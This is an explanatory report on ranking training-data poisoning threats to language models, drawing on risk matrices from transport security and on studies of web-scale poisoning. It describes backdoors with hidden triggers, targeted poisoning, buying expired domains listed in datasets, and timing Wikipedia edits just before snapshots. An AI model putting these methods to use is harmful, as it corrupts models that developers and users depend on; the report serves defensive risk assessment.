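# Ranking data-poisoning threats to AI training by impact and likelihood

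## What is training-data poisoning, and what is a risk matrix for?

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea to a 2006 attack on software that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2008, researchers attacked a spam filter by writing junk emails full of words that people use in ordinary correspondence. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail.

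The same weakness now matters for large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers gather text from the public web, where anyone can publish, and no one reads more than a tiny fraction of it before training.

### How a developer makes a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. It takes in text and predicts what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the training of these models into collecting and cleaning data, a long initial training stage (pretraining), and later stages that make the model useful (post-training).

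Frontier AI companies publish few details of this work, so the best worked example comes from a smaller project. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step. Computing time for the flagship model cost about $2.75 million, while Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. A frontier pipeline is therefore much bigger and probably differs in its details, although OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the same broad kinds of cleaning.

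The first step is crawling, in which a program called a crawler visits web pages and saves copies of them. Common Crawl, a foundation that releases a new crawl of part of the web almost every month, supplied most of the Olmo 3 text. OpenAI and Anthropic also use Common Crawl, and each runs its own crawler.

Most of what a crawler collects never reaches the model. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the readable text from the page code, then used simple rules to remove pages from blocklisted sites, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing copies and near-copies cut that to 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted the rest by topic and quality, and the team used the quality scores to decide how often the model would see each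 document. In one example, the lowest-quality 40% of the text is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times.

No step in this sequence checks for an attacker. The rules catch spam, clutter and repetition, but a well-written false page may have none of these.

In pretraining, the model works through the surviving text and repeatedly guesses the next token (a word or a piece of one), while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make wrong guesses less likely. The Olmo 3 mix held 5.9 trillion tokens. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) also reports more than 10 trillion for Claude Opus 5. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has had little practice at answering requests. The Olmo team then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and examples of following instructions.

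Pretraining data comes mainly from people who write web pages, many of whom don't know they are supplying it. OpenAI and Anthropic also obtain private datasets from other organisations and use AI-generated text, and Anthropic uses printed texts it has acquired.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers. NIST describes this data as small in quantity and high in quality, the reverse of raw web text. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically get it from crowd workers or open-source contributors, whose contributions they find hard to vet. Frontier companies also use other sources. OpenAI reports that its vendors create training data, experienced professionals helped it build examples of real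 knowledge work, and its own earlier models generated synthetic data. A fault in an older model could therefore pass into a newer one.

In preference training, which comes next, the model produces several answers to one prompt and human raters rank them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Another AI model can replace the human raters, which makes it easier to collect rankings in bulk, but the rankings may reflect that model's biases.

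In reinforcement learning, the model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training reinforces whatever scored well. For mathematics and code, the developer can often skip the reward model and check directly whether an answer is right. The data at this stage consists of prompts, rankings and checks, which come from raters, contractors and other AI models. Developers usually keep revising the rankings, the prompts and the reward model after the first pass.

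*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says that anybody can reach pretraining data by putting text on the web, but that arbitrary web users cannot reach the later stages of training. The separation is probably less strict than that. OpenAI and Anthropic both train on some conversations with their products, depending on users' settings and choices, so ordinary customers do supply some data, though neither company states which stage uses it. An attacker might also take a job with a data contractor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises this possibility and adds that researchers know less about how feasible it is.

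Outsiders cannot check much of this for themselves. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, searched for these summaries and found 39, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). None listed the specific websites the developer had crawled, and most developers that used Common Crawl did not state which version.

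### What an attacker might want

Researchers use the word "poisoning" inconsistently. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the training data and the victim trains the model, from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Wang, Wang and Ban) also uses the term for false data sent to a system already in operation. The narrow sense is the useful one for language models because it describes what an outsider with a website could attempt.

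Some attackers want to degrade the whole model. For example, a group that resents AI companies might fill many web pages with plausible but wrong arithmetic and garbled prose. If enough of it got into the training data, the model would do worse at almost everything. NIST calls this an availability attack and notes that developers can usually detect it because standard performance scores fall. By then, the developer has already paid for the training.

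Other attackers want to change what the model says about one subject. Suppose a maker of electric kettles publishes hundreds of pages, under many different names, falsely claiming that a rival's kettle catches fire. A model trained on them might warn every shopper against the rival but answer all other questions normally. Its general test scores would not change, and the developer would notice only if somebody asked about kettles. This is targeted poisoning, which NIST considers notoriously hard to defend against. It also overlaps with ordinary marketing. Common Crawl has told businesses that they need their content in AI training data if customers are to find them, and an honest kettle maker who follows that advice is also trying to influence what models say, but without lying.

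The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs until a request mentions a certain made-up village, the trigger, and then leave out the password check. A backdoor could also switch off a model's refusals, so that anyone who knows the trigger can get help the developer meant to withhold. Ordinary evaluation can easily miss a backdoor because testers have no reason to include the trigger.

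With a backdoor, someone must also get the trigger in front of the finished model, either by typing it or by placing it in a web page or file that the model will later read. The kettle maker doesn't need to do this, because shoppers will type the rival's name unprompted. The two aims are harder to tell apart when the trigger is a word that ordinary people use. The difference then matters mostly for impact, because a common word affects many unsuspecting users, while a secret one lets the attacker control when the harm occurs.

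### Why a developer has to rank its defences

Training datasets are too large for people to find and remove the poison by reading them. Common Crawl's November 2026 release alone holds 2.2 billion pages, and the next release follows within weeks. A person who checked one page a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 18,000 years to finish the November release.

That leaves partial measures, each of which costs money and staff time:

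- Automated filters can screen the whole corpus, but NIST warns that finding poisoned data in a large one may be very difficult. Filters work best when the poison is plentiful and looks unlike its surroundings, and a careful attacker will avoid both. A stricter filter also throws away more good text.
- Provenance checks establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. A dataset's publisher can, for example, issue a digital fingerprint of each file, which the developer compares with what it downloads. This catches a page that somebody swapped after the publisher listed it. It does nothing about a page that was false from the beginning.
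- Audits can examine the people who supply data or the finished model. Methods for inspecting a model exist, but researchers designed most of them for image classifiers, and one of them requires the training of thousands of comparison models.
- Retraining removes the effect of bad data once somebody has found it, and the price depends on where the data entered. Of the 56 days that the Olmo team spent on its 32-billion-parameter model, about 47 went on pretraining and the rounds that directly follow it, and only nine on post-training. Poison in the web text would mean repeating nearly everything.

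These measures are poor substitutes for one another. Vetting can catch a dishonest contractor, but stopping a false web page takes a better web filter. A developer with a fixed security budget has to decide which attack to worry about first, and it would like a better reason for the choice than that its staff recently read a paper about that attack.

### Risk as impact times likelihood

A common way to make such a choice is to score each threat by its risk, where

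risk = impact × likelihood.

Impact is how much damage a threat would do, and likelihood is how probable it is. Analysts often lack exact figures for either, so they rate both as low, medium or high and place each threat in a grid called a risk matrix. Wang and colleagues use one for attacks on traffic data and write impact first, so (H, L) means high impact and low likelihood.

A shopkeeper might worry about fire and shoplifting. A fire could destroy the business, but few shops burn down. Shoplifters come every week but take little.

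| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | (L, H) Shoplifting | (M, H) | (H, H) |
| **Medium likelihood** | (L, M) | (M, M) | (H, M) |
| **Low likelihood** | (L, L) | (M, L) | (H, L) Fire |

Threats in the top right corner deserve attention first, and those in the bottom left can wait. The shopkeeper's two threats are in the other two corners. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, fire scores 3 × 1 and shoplifting 1 × 3, so they rank equally. Suppose an electrician then finds old wiring in the ceiling, and the shopkeeper raises the likelihood of fire to medium. That change alone doubles the score for fire to 6 and puts new wiring ahead of security cameras, even though a fire would do no more damage than before.

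A shopkeeper can roughly estimate the likelihood of fire or theft, because fire services count fires and a stocktake shows how much stock is missing. Poisoned text is harder to count because the people who plant it have reason to hide it. A developer that finds none in its corpus cannot easily tell whether there was none or its filters missed it.

Ranking attacks on training data in the matrix requires a likelihood for each attack. It is unclear whether anyone can estimate that likelihood for data from the web.

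## How does transportation security score attacks on data?

Transportation researchers have few recorded attacks to count, so they judge an attack's likelihood mainly by what the attacker would need to know, which data they could change, and how they would choose the changes.

### Where the method comes from

In February 2013, a US executive order directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security applied the framework to transport in the *Transportation Systems Sector Cybersecurity Framework Implementation Guidance* (2015). Later researchers cite this guidance as a reason to assess risk but take their risk formula from a series of security primers for transport agencies.

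*Update of Security 101* (2020), one of these primers, from the National Academies, divides risk into threat (who might attack, and how), vulnerability (the weakness they would exploit) and consequence (the damage). The National Academies also describe a 2006 case in Los Angeles, in which engineers in a labour dispute broke into the city's traffic control computer and jammed junctions near freeway entrances and other busy places. The threat was a group of aggrieved employees, the vulnerability was a computer they could get into, and the consequence was congestion that took four days to clear.

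A risk matrix combines threat and vulnerability into likelihood. The primer repeats NIST's 2012 instructions to consider the attacker's capability and intent, the target's weaknesses, and the safeguards already in place.

The primer offers little help with quantifying these risks. Insurers can price fire and flood coverage because they have long records of losses, but the National Academies say that insurers have no reliable way to price terrorism coverage. Nearly all risk assessment in transport therefore relies on tables or matrices with verbal ratings. The records of past attacks are also incomplete. The National Academies cite an estimate that as many as 75% of physical security breaches go unreported, and researchers know even less about how many cyberattacks do.

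### A trial on traffic signals

*On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to false data. A connected car broadcasts its position, speed, acceleration and heading by radio, and some experimental traffic signals use these messages to set how long each light stays green. Someone who tampers with their own car's radio can broadcast data for a trip the car never made. Feng and colleagues consider this the most realistic attack on such signals because the attacker doesn't need to break into the city's equipment.

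They write the risk of the attack as

R(Ω) = ∫_Ω F(B) p(B) dB

Here B is one false journey, F(B) is its impact, p(B) is its likelihood, and Ω is the set of all false journeys an attacker could send. The integral adds up impact times likelihood over all these journeys.

Feng and colleagues call the likelihood, p(B), "very difficult to estimate" because they know of no attack on such a system. They attribute the absence of attacks largely to the technology still being in development. When they design a defence, they assume that every false journey is equally likely and equally harmful. The risk then depends only on how many false journeys are possible, so the defender tries to rule out as many as it can.

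The defence uses three checks. The first rejects messages with impossible values, such as an absurd speed. The second rejects a series of messages that breaks the laws of physics, and the third rejects a whole journey that doesn't fit the surrounding traffic.

Assuming that all false journeys are equally likely can overstate the benefit of blocking some of them. Blocking half would halve the risk if each had its own fixed chance of being sent, but a determined attacker will switch to one of the journeys that remain, making those more likely than before. The total risk then falls only if the remaining journeys do less harm. Feng and colleagues give some reason to expect this: a more cautious false journey is harder to detect but typically disrupts traffic less.

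Tests at a site in Michigan measured the impact of attacks without waiting for a real one. They combined simulated traffic with real radio equipment and let the attacker fake at most one vehicle per signal cycle. In one version of the attack, the false vehicle appeared to be approaching slowly, so the controller held the light green for it. This raised the average delay by 23.0% when every car was connected and by 17.6% when half were. In another version, the false vehicle appeared to be at the back of a 15-car queue, which raised the delay by 8.7%. The filter for whole journeys caught at least 95% of the false vehicles in each test and wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 4.9% of the real ones.

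These tests gave a reasonable estimate of harm at one junction, but not of how often anyone would try the attack, because the researchers launched every attack themselves.

### The four parts of an attack

Wang and colleagues reviewed attacks across the whole of transport and found only one earlier study that had assessed their risk, the one by Feng and colleagues. Their contribution is a way to rate likelihood from a description of the attack. They divide each attack into four parts:

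- The goal is what the attacker wants to achieve. Wang and colleagues sort goals by scale, from a single road user to a local stretch of road to a whole network.
- Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the target's model and data. In a white-box attack they know everything, in a black-box attack they know little or nothing, and a grey-box attack is in between.
- Capability is which data the attacker can change, how much of it, and at what stage.
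- Strategy is the procedure for choosing the changes.

The goal informs the impact rating, and the other three parts inform the likelihood rating.

Their simplest example is a program that sorts vehicles into cars and trucks. It plots each vehicle as a point and draws a straight line between the two groups. The attacker wants to make the program misclassify as many vehicles as possible. The attacker knows exactly how the program works and what data it uses, but can alter the record of only one vehicle, and only slightly. The attacker uses an algorithm to find the altered position that does the most damage. The line shifts to accommodate the false point, and a vehicle that was classified correctly is now misclassified.

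Wang and colleagues express attacks of this kind as a two-level optimisation problem:

max over δ of O(V, M, θ*)

subject to δ ∈ Δ and θ* ∈ S(D_c ∪ D_p^δ, M, θ)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the car-and-truck example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The change the attacker makes to the data | How far they move one vehicle's point |
| Δ | All the changes open to the attacker | A small circle around that point |
| D_c | The clean data | The points for all the other vehicles |
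| D_p^δ | The poisoned data after the change δ | The moved point |
| M | The learning model | A program that separates groups with a straight line |
| θ | The model's adjustable values | The possible positions of the line |
| S | The process that turns data into a result | Fitting the line to the points |
| θ* | The result of that process | The line's final position |
| V | Data on which the attacker measures success | Vehicles with correct records, kept for testing |
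| O | The quantity the attacker wants to maximise | The classification error on those vehicles |

The symbol ∪ means that the program trains on the clean and poisoned data together. At the lower level, the victim's program fits its line as usual to whatever data it receives. At the upper level, the attacker chooses δ. The problem needs two levels because the attacker can't move the line directly, so they can only change a point and predict how the line will move.

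Δ represents the attacker's limits. To keep a change δ inconspicuous, researchers usually require ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a small number that caps the size of the change.

The usual way to solve the problem is to improve the attack in small steps. At each step the attacker calculates

∇_δ O = ∇_θ* O × ∇_δ θ*

The left side is how much the attacker gains from a small change to the data. It equals the gain from a small shift in the line, multiplied by how far the line shifts when the data changes. The attacker moves the data point in the direction that increases the gain most, then repeats the calculation.

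This works only if the result responds smoothly to the data, and Wang and colleagues note that it often doesn't. The calculation also becomes very demanding when a model has millions of adjustable values. An attacker who can't see the target model can build a substitute, work out the best changes against it, and hope they also work on the target.

The same formula can describe a backdoor, where the attacker looks for changes that leave the model accurate on ordinary data but make it fail on data that contains a trigger. Wang and colleagues found few examples of backdoors in transport.

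### How the parts become a rating

Wang and colleagues take their rating definitions from a 2002 NIST guide. The guide also assigns numbers to the levels, but they use only the words.

| Rating | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very costly loss of major assets, death or serious injury, or significant harm to an organisation's mission, reputation or interests | The attacker is highly motivated and capable, and the defences are ineffective |
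| Medium | Costly loss of assets, injury, or harm to the organisation's mission, reputation or interests | The attacker is motivated and capable, but defences may get in the way |
| Low | Loss of some assets, or a noticeable effect on the organisation's mission, reputation or interests | The attacker lacks motive or capability, or defences prevent or greatly hinder the attack |

Under these definitions, an assessor has to judge whether anybody wants to carry out the attack. The assessor cannot determine that from knowledge, capability and strategy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that many existing studies give no reason why anyone would launch the attack they describe.

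They then give a rule for each of the three parts.

White-box attacks, which require full **knowledge** of the system, are more likely to succeed once launched because the attacker can target known weaknesses and refine the attack. But few people can get that knowledge of a commercial system, so these attacks are rare. Black-box attacks are more practical to launch but more likely to fail, because the attacker has to use trial and error.

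This rule pushes the rating in both directions at once. Wang and colleagues define likelihood as covering both how often people try an attack and how often it succeeds once tried. In other words,

likelihood = chance of an attempt × chance of success if attempted.

Higher knowledge requirements reduce the first term and raise the second. The product can rise or fall depending on the sizes of these changes, which the rule does not specify.

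Suppose one attack on a traffic signal requires its source code. Each year there is a 2% chance that somebody obtains the code and tries the attack, which then works 90% of the time. Another attack requires only a radio. There is a 60% chance each year that somebody tries it, but it works only 3% of the time. Both attacks have a likelihood of 1.8% a year, so they would get the same rating, but they need different defences. Protecting the source code better would stop the first attack but not the second. If somebody found a way to make the radio attack work 30% of the time, its likelihood would rise to 18% even if no more people tried it.

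Wang and colleagues partly recognise this. They conclude that the assessor must consider what the attack requires and how practical that is, and that the answer could depend on the situation.

**Capability.** An attacker who can change live data has an advantage over one who can change only training data, because they can see how the system behaves in real conditions and adjust. Wang and colleagues also expect small changes to measurements to succeed more often than false labels, such as calling a car a truck, because false labels are easier to notice.

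**Strategy.** An attack is more likely to succeed if it solves the two-level problem for its particular target. If the attacker has to model a system that changes over time, such as moving traffic, the model may be inaccurate, and the attack tends to get a medium rating. If the system is so complex that the attacker can only approximate it, the attack may be even less effective.

The rules for capability and strategy are both about success. Neither gives any indication of how often people will try.

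### The 22 scores

Wang and colleagues apply the method to 22 kinds of attack. Impact comes first in each pair.

| Score | Number | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| (H, H) | 6 | Satellite-navigation spoofing; false data in car navigation systems; false vehicle data sent to connected traffic signals; false data and fake identities in links between vehicles and the cloud; corruption of traffic data where it is collected or stored; attacks on traffic estimates and forecasts |
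| (H, M) | 7 | Camera spoofing; attacks on route planning within a car; manipulation of a self-driving car's behaviour; attacks on vehicle control; attacks on signals at motorway entrances; false data from roadside units; attacks on vehicle charging |
| (H, L) | 2 | Attacks on combined positioning sensors; false information on electronic road signs |
| (M, M) | 5 | Attacks on positioning by mapping the surroundings; fake vehicles; false messages between vehicles; delayed or replayed messages; attacks on fixed-time traffic signals |
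| (M, L) | 1 | Lidar spoofing |
| (L, L) | 1 | Radar spoofing |

Fifteen of the 22 attacks have high impact, so their order depends only on likelihood. With ratings counted from 1 to 3 as before, a high-impact attack scores 9, 6 or 3.

Satellite-navigation spoofing is one of three attacks that show how the method works in practice. The attacker broadcasts false signals that gradually pull a car's calculated position away from its real one. Wang and colleagues rate the impact as high because the car could leave a safe path and crash. They also rate the likelihood as high because the attack acts on live data, the changes can be too small to notice, and security researchers have long treated spoofing as a serious threat.

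Many advanced cars combine satellite signals with readings from cameras, motion sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A false satellite position then has to get past the other sensors. Researchers have built an attack that can do this, and it could disrupt driving software used in real products. The potential harm is much the same as before, so the impact is still high, but Wang and colleagues rate the likelihood as low. They don't explain the low rating, but they do say that simple tactics fail against combined sensors and that attackers have to study such a system closely to find its weaknesses. The change from high to low likelihood cuts the score from 9 to 3.

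In lidar spoofing, an attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor to make the car detect its surroundings incorrectly. The impact is medium because camera data is often used to check the lidar data. The likelihood is low, apparently because the attacker knows little about the system and has to approximate how it will respond.

Extra sensors reduce the impact of lidar spoofing, but they seem to reduce the likelihood of attacks on combined positioning. NIST's definitions treat defences as part of likelihood, so an assessor who followed them strictly might score lidar spoofing differently.

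### Do the scores follow the rules?

Wang and colleagues also record the knowledge, capability and strategy for each attack, which makes it possible to check the scores against the rules.

An attacker's knowledge of the model predicts little about how likely the attack is rated. Of the 15 attacks listed as purely white-box, four have high likelihood, eight have medium and three have low. This spread is to be expected from a rule under which knowledge can raise or lower the likelihood.

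The scores don't clearly follow the capability rule either. Lidar spoofing and camera spoofing have the same entries for goal, knowledge and strategy, but the lidar attack changes measurements in live data, while the camera attack changes labels in training data. Under the rule, both differences should make the lidar attack more likely to succeed, and Wang and colleagues use it as an example of a high success rate. Yet they give it a low likelihood and the camera attack a medium one. Elsewhere they describe camera spoofing as an attack optimised for its target, which might explain the difference.

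Strategy matches the scores much better.

| Strategy | High likelihood | Medium likelihood | Low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the target with the two-level formula | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Based on a model of a changing system | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Based on an approximation of a complex system | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None given | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The five optimised attacks and satellite spoofing are the only attacks with high likelihood. One of the five, the attack on traffic estimates and forecasts, can also use an approximation.

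This pattern is a problem for anyone who wants to use the scores to set priorities. The strategy entry describes how researchers worked out the attack. A sophisticated algorithm may well make an attack more effective, but it is weak evidence that criminals or hostile states are about to use it. The attack on connected traffic signals is the clearest case, with a high likelihood score even though Feng and colleagues knew of no real example and caught at least 95% of the false vehicles in their tests.

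Even the complete set of entries doesn't determine a score. Satellite spoofing and the attack on positioning by mapping the surroundings have identical entries for all four parts, but one scores (H, H) and the other (M, M). Wang and colleagues must therefore have used other information or their own judgement. That is reasonable, but another assessor with the same table could reach a different ranking.

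Electronic road signs are a rare case where the score can be compared with real events. The National Academies describe these signs as a frequent target for hackers, who usually post jokes or obscenities. In 2014 a hacker changed several signs in different places at once. None of the incidents the National Academies describe caused an accident. Judging by these incidents, the attack has a high likelihood and a low impact, but Wang and colleagues score it as high impact and low likelihood (H, L). They may have had a more serious attack in mind, such as a false instruction intended to cause a crash. If so, the score depends heavily on how the assessor describes the threat, because changing a road sign and changing one to kill people belong in different corners of the matrix.

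A more basic limitation is that few of the scores concern training data. Because Wang and colleagues include attacks on live systems, only five of the 22 entries mention the training stage, and two of those could involve either training or live use. Most entries involve deceiving a finished system, where the attacker can often see within seconds whether the deception worked.

Wang and colleagues call their scores tentative and their framework subjective, and say that both impact and likelihood need real-world data. Most of the vehicle attacks they reviewed had been tested mainly in simulation. They also considered an earlier attempt to calculate vehicle risks from a national database of software flaws, but doubted it would help much because the database covers general software and has little to do with false traffic data.

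The scores are best read as the opinions of two or three informed people at the time. They can help start a discussion about defences, but they are a poor basis for choosing between an attack scored 9 and one scored 6.

### Rating how easy an attack would be

The car industry has a method that avoids some of these problems. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity published in 2021, combines impact with attack feasibility. Attack feasibility is how easily someone could carry out an attack, regardless of whether anyone will try.

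The standard allows several ways to rate feasibility. One, adapted from an older method for testing security products, gives points for five things the attacker would need, and more points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day: 0. Up to a week: 1. Up to a month: 4. Up to six months: 17. Longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson: 0. Proficient person: 3. Expert: 6. Several experts in different fields: 8 |
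| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0. Restricted: 3. Confidential: 7. Strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0. Easy: 1. Moderate: 4. Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0. Specialised: 4. Custom-built: 7. Several custom-built items: 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness as well as developing and carrying out the attack. Knowledge of the item means information about the part under attack, such as its design documents. The window of opportunity is the access the attacker needs. The window is unlimited if the attack can be carried out over the internet at any hour, and difficult if the attacker must take a locked car apart.

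The assessor adds up the points. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Consider the car radio that sends false messages to a traffic signal. An assessor might reason as follows:

- The attacker needs about a month to find a flaw in the radio and learn how the signal responds (4 points).
- The work requires an expert (6 points).
- They can learn enough from public information and from watching the signal, as the attacker in Feng and colleagues' tests did (0 points).
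- They own the car, but they have to be within radio range of the junction or have equipment there (1 point).
- They need specialised radio equipment, which they can buy (4 points).

The total is 15, so feasibility is medium.

This method removes the contradiction in the knowledge rule. If an attack requires confidential information, it gets more points, which lowers its feasibility rating. The assessor doesn't have to weigh that against the possibility that a well-informed attacker would do better. The assessor also records a separate judgement for each factor, so a colleague who disagrees with the rating can see which factors they would judge differently.

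The drawback is that an easy attack gets a high rating even if nobody has a reason to carry it out. A manufacturer that ranked threats by feasibility and impact alone could spend a lot of money defending against attacks that never come. To avoid this, it would need to estimate motive separately.

The points can also give a false impression of precision. If the assessor thinks the radio attack would take six months instead of one, the total rises from 15 to 28 and feasibility drops from medium to very low. If the assessor thinks it would take only a week, the total is 12 and feasibility is high. Experts could easily disagree by that much about an attack that nobody has attempted.

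A rating can also go out of date. If somebody published a working tool for the radio attack, with instructions, a layperson could carry it out in a day. The only remaining points would be 1 for access and 4 for equipment, so the total would fall to 5 even though the car and the traffic signal had not changed.

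## Who can put data into a frontier model's training set?

An attacker can put data on the public web without the kind of access needed to tamper with traffic data. Sending false data to a traffic signal requires a radio near the junction, and corrupting stored traffic data requires a way into the computers that hold it. Wang and colleagues count such access as part of the attacker's capability.

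Publishing a page doesn't guarantee that a developer will train on it. Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker already controls a share of the training data, and measures the damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get that share of a real dataset. They found that someone with little money or skill, who knows only what the dataset's maintainers have published, could take over web pages that the dataset already lists or edit a page shortly before somebody copies it.

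### Buying pages that a dataset already lists

Many large image datasets consist of web addresses rather than images. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption. Developers have to download the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the maintainers made the list, and trust that each address still leads to the image the maintainers found there.

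Carlini and colleagues call an attack on this trust split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and the developer see different things at the same address. Suppose a gardening club posts a photo of its tomatoes, and a dataset records the photo's address and caption. The club later stops paying for its domain name. A stranger buys the name and puts a different picture at the same address. Anyone who then downloads the dataset gets the stranger's picture with the club's caption.

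Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned images. They looked up every domain in 2022 to see which had expired, then checked which of those were for sale. Six of the ten show the range:

| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Minimum share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
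| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60. Older datasets are generally easier targets because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the websites had closed in the meantime.

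An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the listed images. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed addresses they controlled and at least half of its requests to those domains were for listed images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

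They also tested whether an attacker who can't change the captions could still affect a model by swapping the pictures. They trained an image-recognition model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced pictures from domains that were for sale. For each target, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model gave the attacker's chosen label to six of ten target images. In a parallel test, a filter for sexual and other unsafe images wrongly flagged nine of ten harmless images.

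The researchers never poisoned anyone else's data. Their servers answered every image request with a "not found" error, and each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner. The purchases and downloads were real, but the poisoned images existed only on the researchers' own machines. The test is good evidence that the attack was possible in 2022, although a real attacker might have run into obstacles that it missed.

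Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already done this. In CC-3M, the only domain with both a new owner and changed pictures belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement for every request. They also checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

Split-view poisoning matters less for text than for images, because text datasets usually come as stored copies, which don't change when a website does. An employee of Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, explains in *File checksums*, a discussion started by the user jwkirchenbauer, that users can check each downloaded file against a digital fingerprint. But an attacker can poison text without exploiting a gap between checking and downloading. They can buy an expired domain and wait for the next crawl, which may revisit the address and collect a new page that nobody has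 checked.

### Editing a page just before somebody copies it

An attacker can sometimes add text to a page they don't own. According to *HelloFresh* (2024), anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages without an account, and the changes appear immediately. Volunteers review the changes afterward, and they reversed about 300,000 of the roughly 7 million edits made in January 2024.

Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind it, publishes on a schedule. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. But an edit that is present when Wikimedia copies the page stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it five minutes later. An attacker can therefore time a malicious edit to appear just before Wikimedia copies the page,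 which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning poisoning.

The attacker has to know when Wikimedia will copy a particular article. At the time of the study, Wikimedia started a snapshot of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day to finish it. Several programs worked in parallel, and each went through its share of the articles in numerical order at a steady speed. The attacker could therefore estimate the time for article *i* from the previous snapshot:

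t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_0 is when the new snapshot starts, t_0,prev is when the previous one started, and t_i,prev is when the previous one reached the article. If the previous snapshot began at midnight and reached the article on kettles at 9:40 a.m., the new one will probably reach that article about 9 hours and 40 minutes after starting.

Wikimedia published the time of every edit, but not the time it copied each article. An edit must have come before the copy if it appears in the snapshot, and after it if it doesn't. Edits to neighbouring articles further narrow the range of possible copy times. Most of the resulting predictions were accurate to within about half an hour.

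If the attacker edits too early, a volunteer may remove the edit before the copy. If they edit too late, they miss the copy altogether. Carlini and colleagues calculated the share of edits that would get through as

A(a) = (1/|D|) × Σ_i (1 − r_i(a)) × (1 − m_i(a))

where

- D is the set of articles, and the sum runs over all of them;
- a is how far the attacker shifts the edit from the predicted time;
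- r_i(a) is the probability that a volunteer removes the edit before the copy;
- m_i(a) is 1 if the edit comes too late, and 0 otherwise.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" used 18 months of past edits to estimate how quickly Wikipedia volunteers remove malicious edits. About 32% of the edits that volunteers removed had lasted more than an hour. If an attacker chose the best time to edit before each article was copied into a snapshot, an estimated 6.5% of the malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

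The 6.5% figure from Carlini and colleagues is more useful as the chance that a single malicious edit succeeds, about one in 15. They describe it as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison, but that would require editing every article, and Wikipedia would block the attacker long before they finished. The estimate is cautious because it assumes the worst case for the attacker's timing and allows only one attempt per article. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

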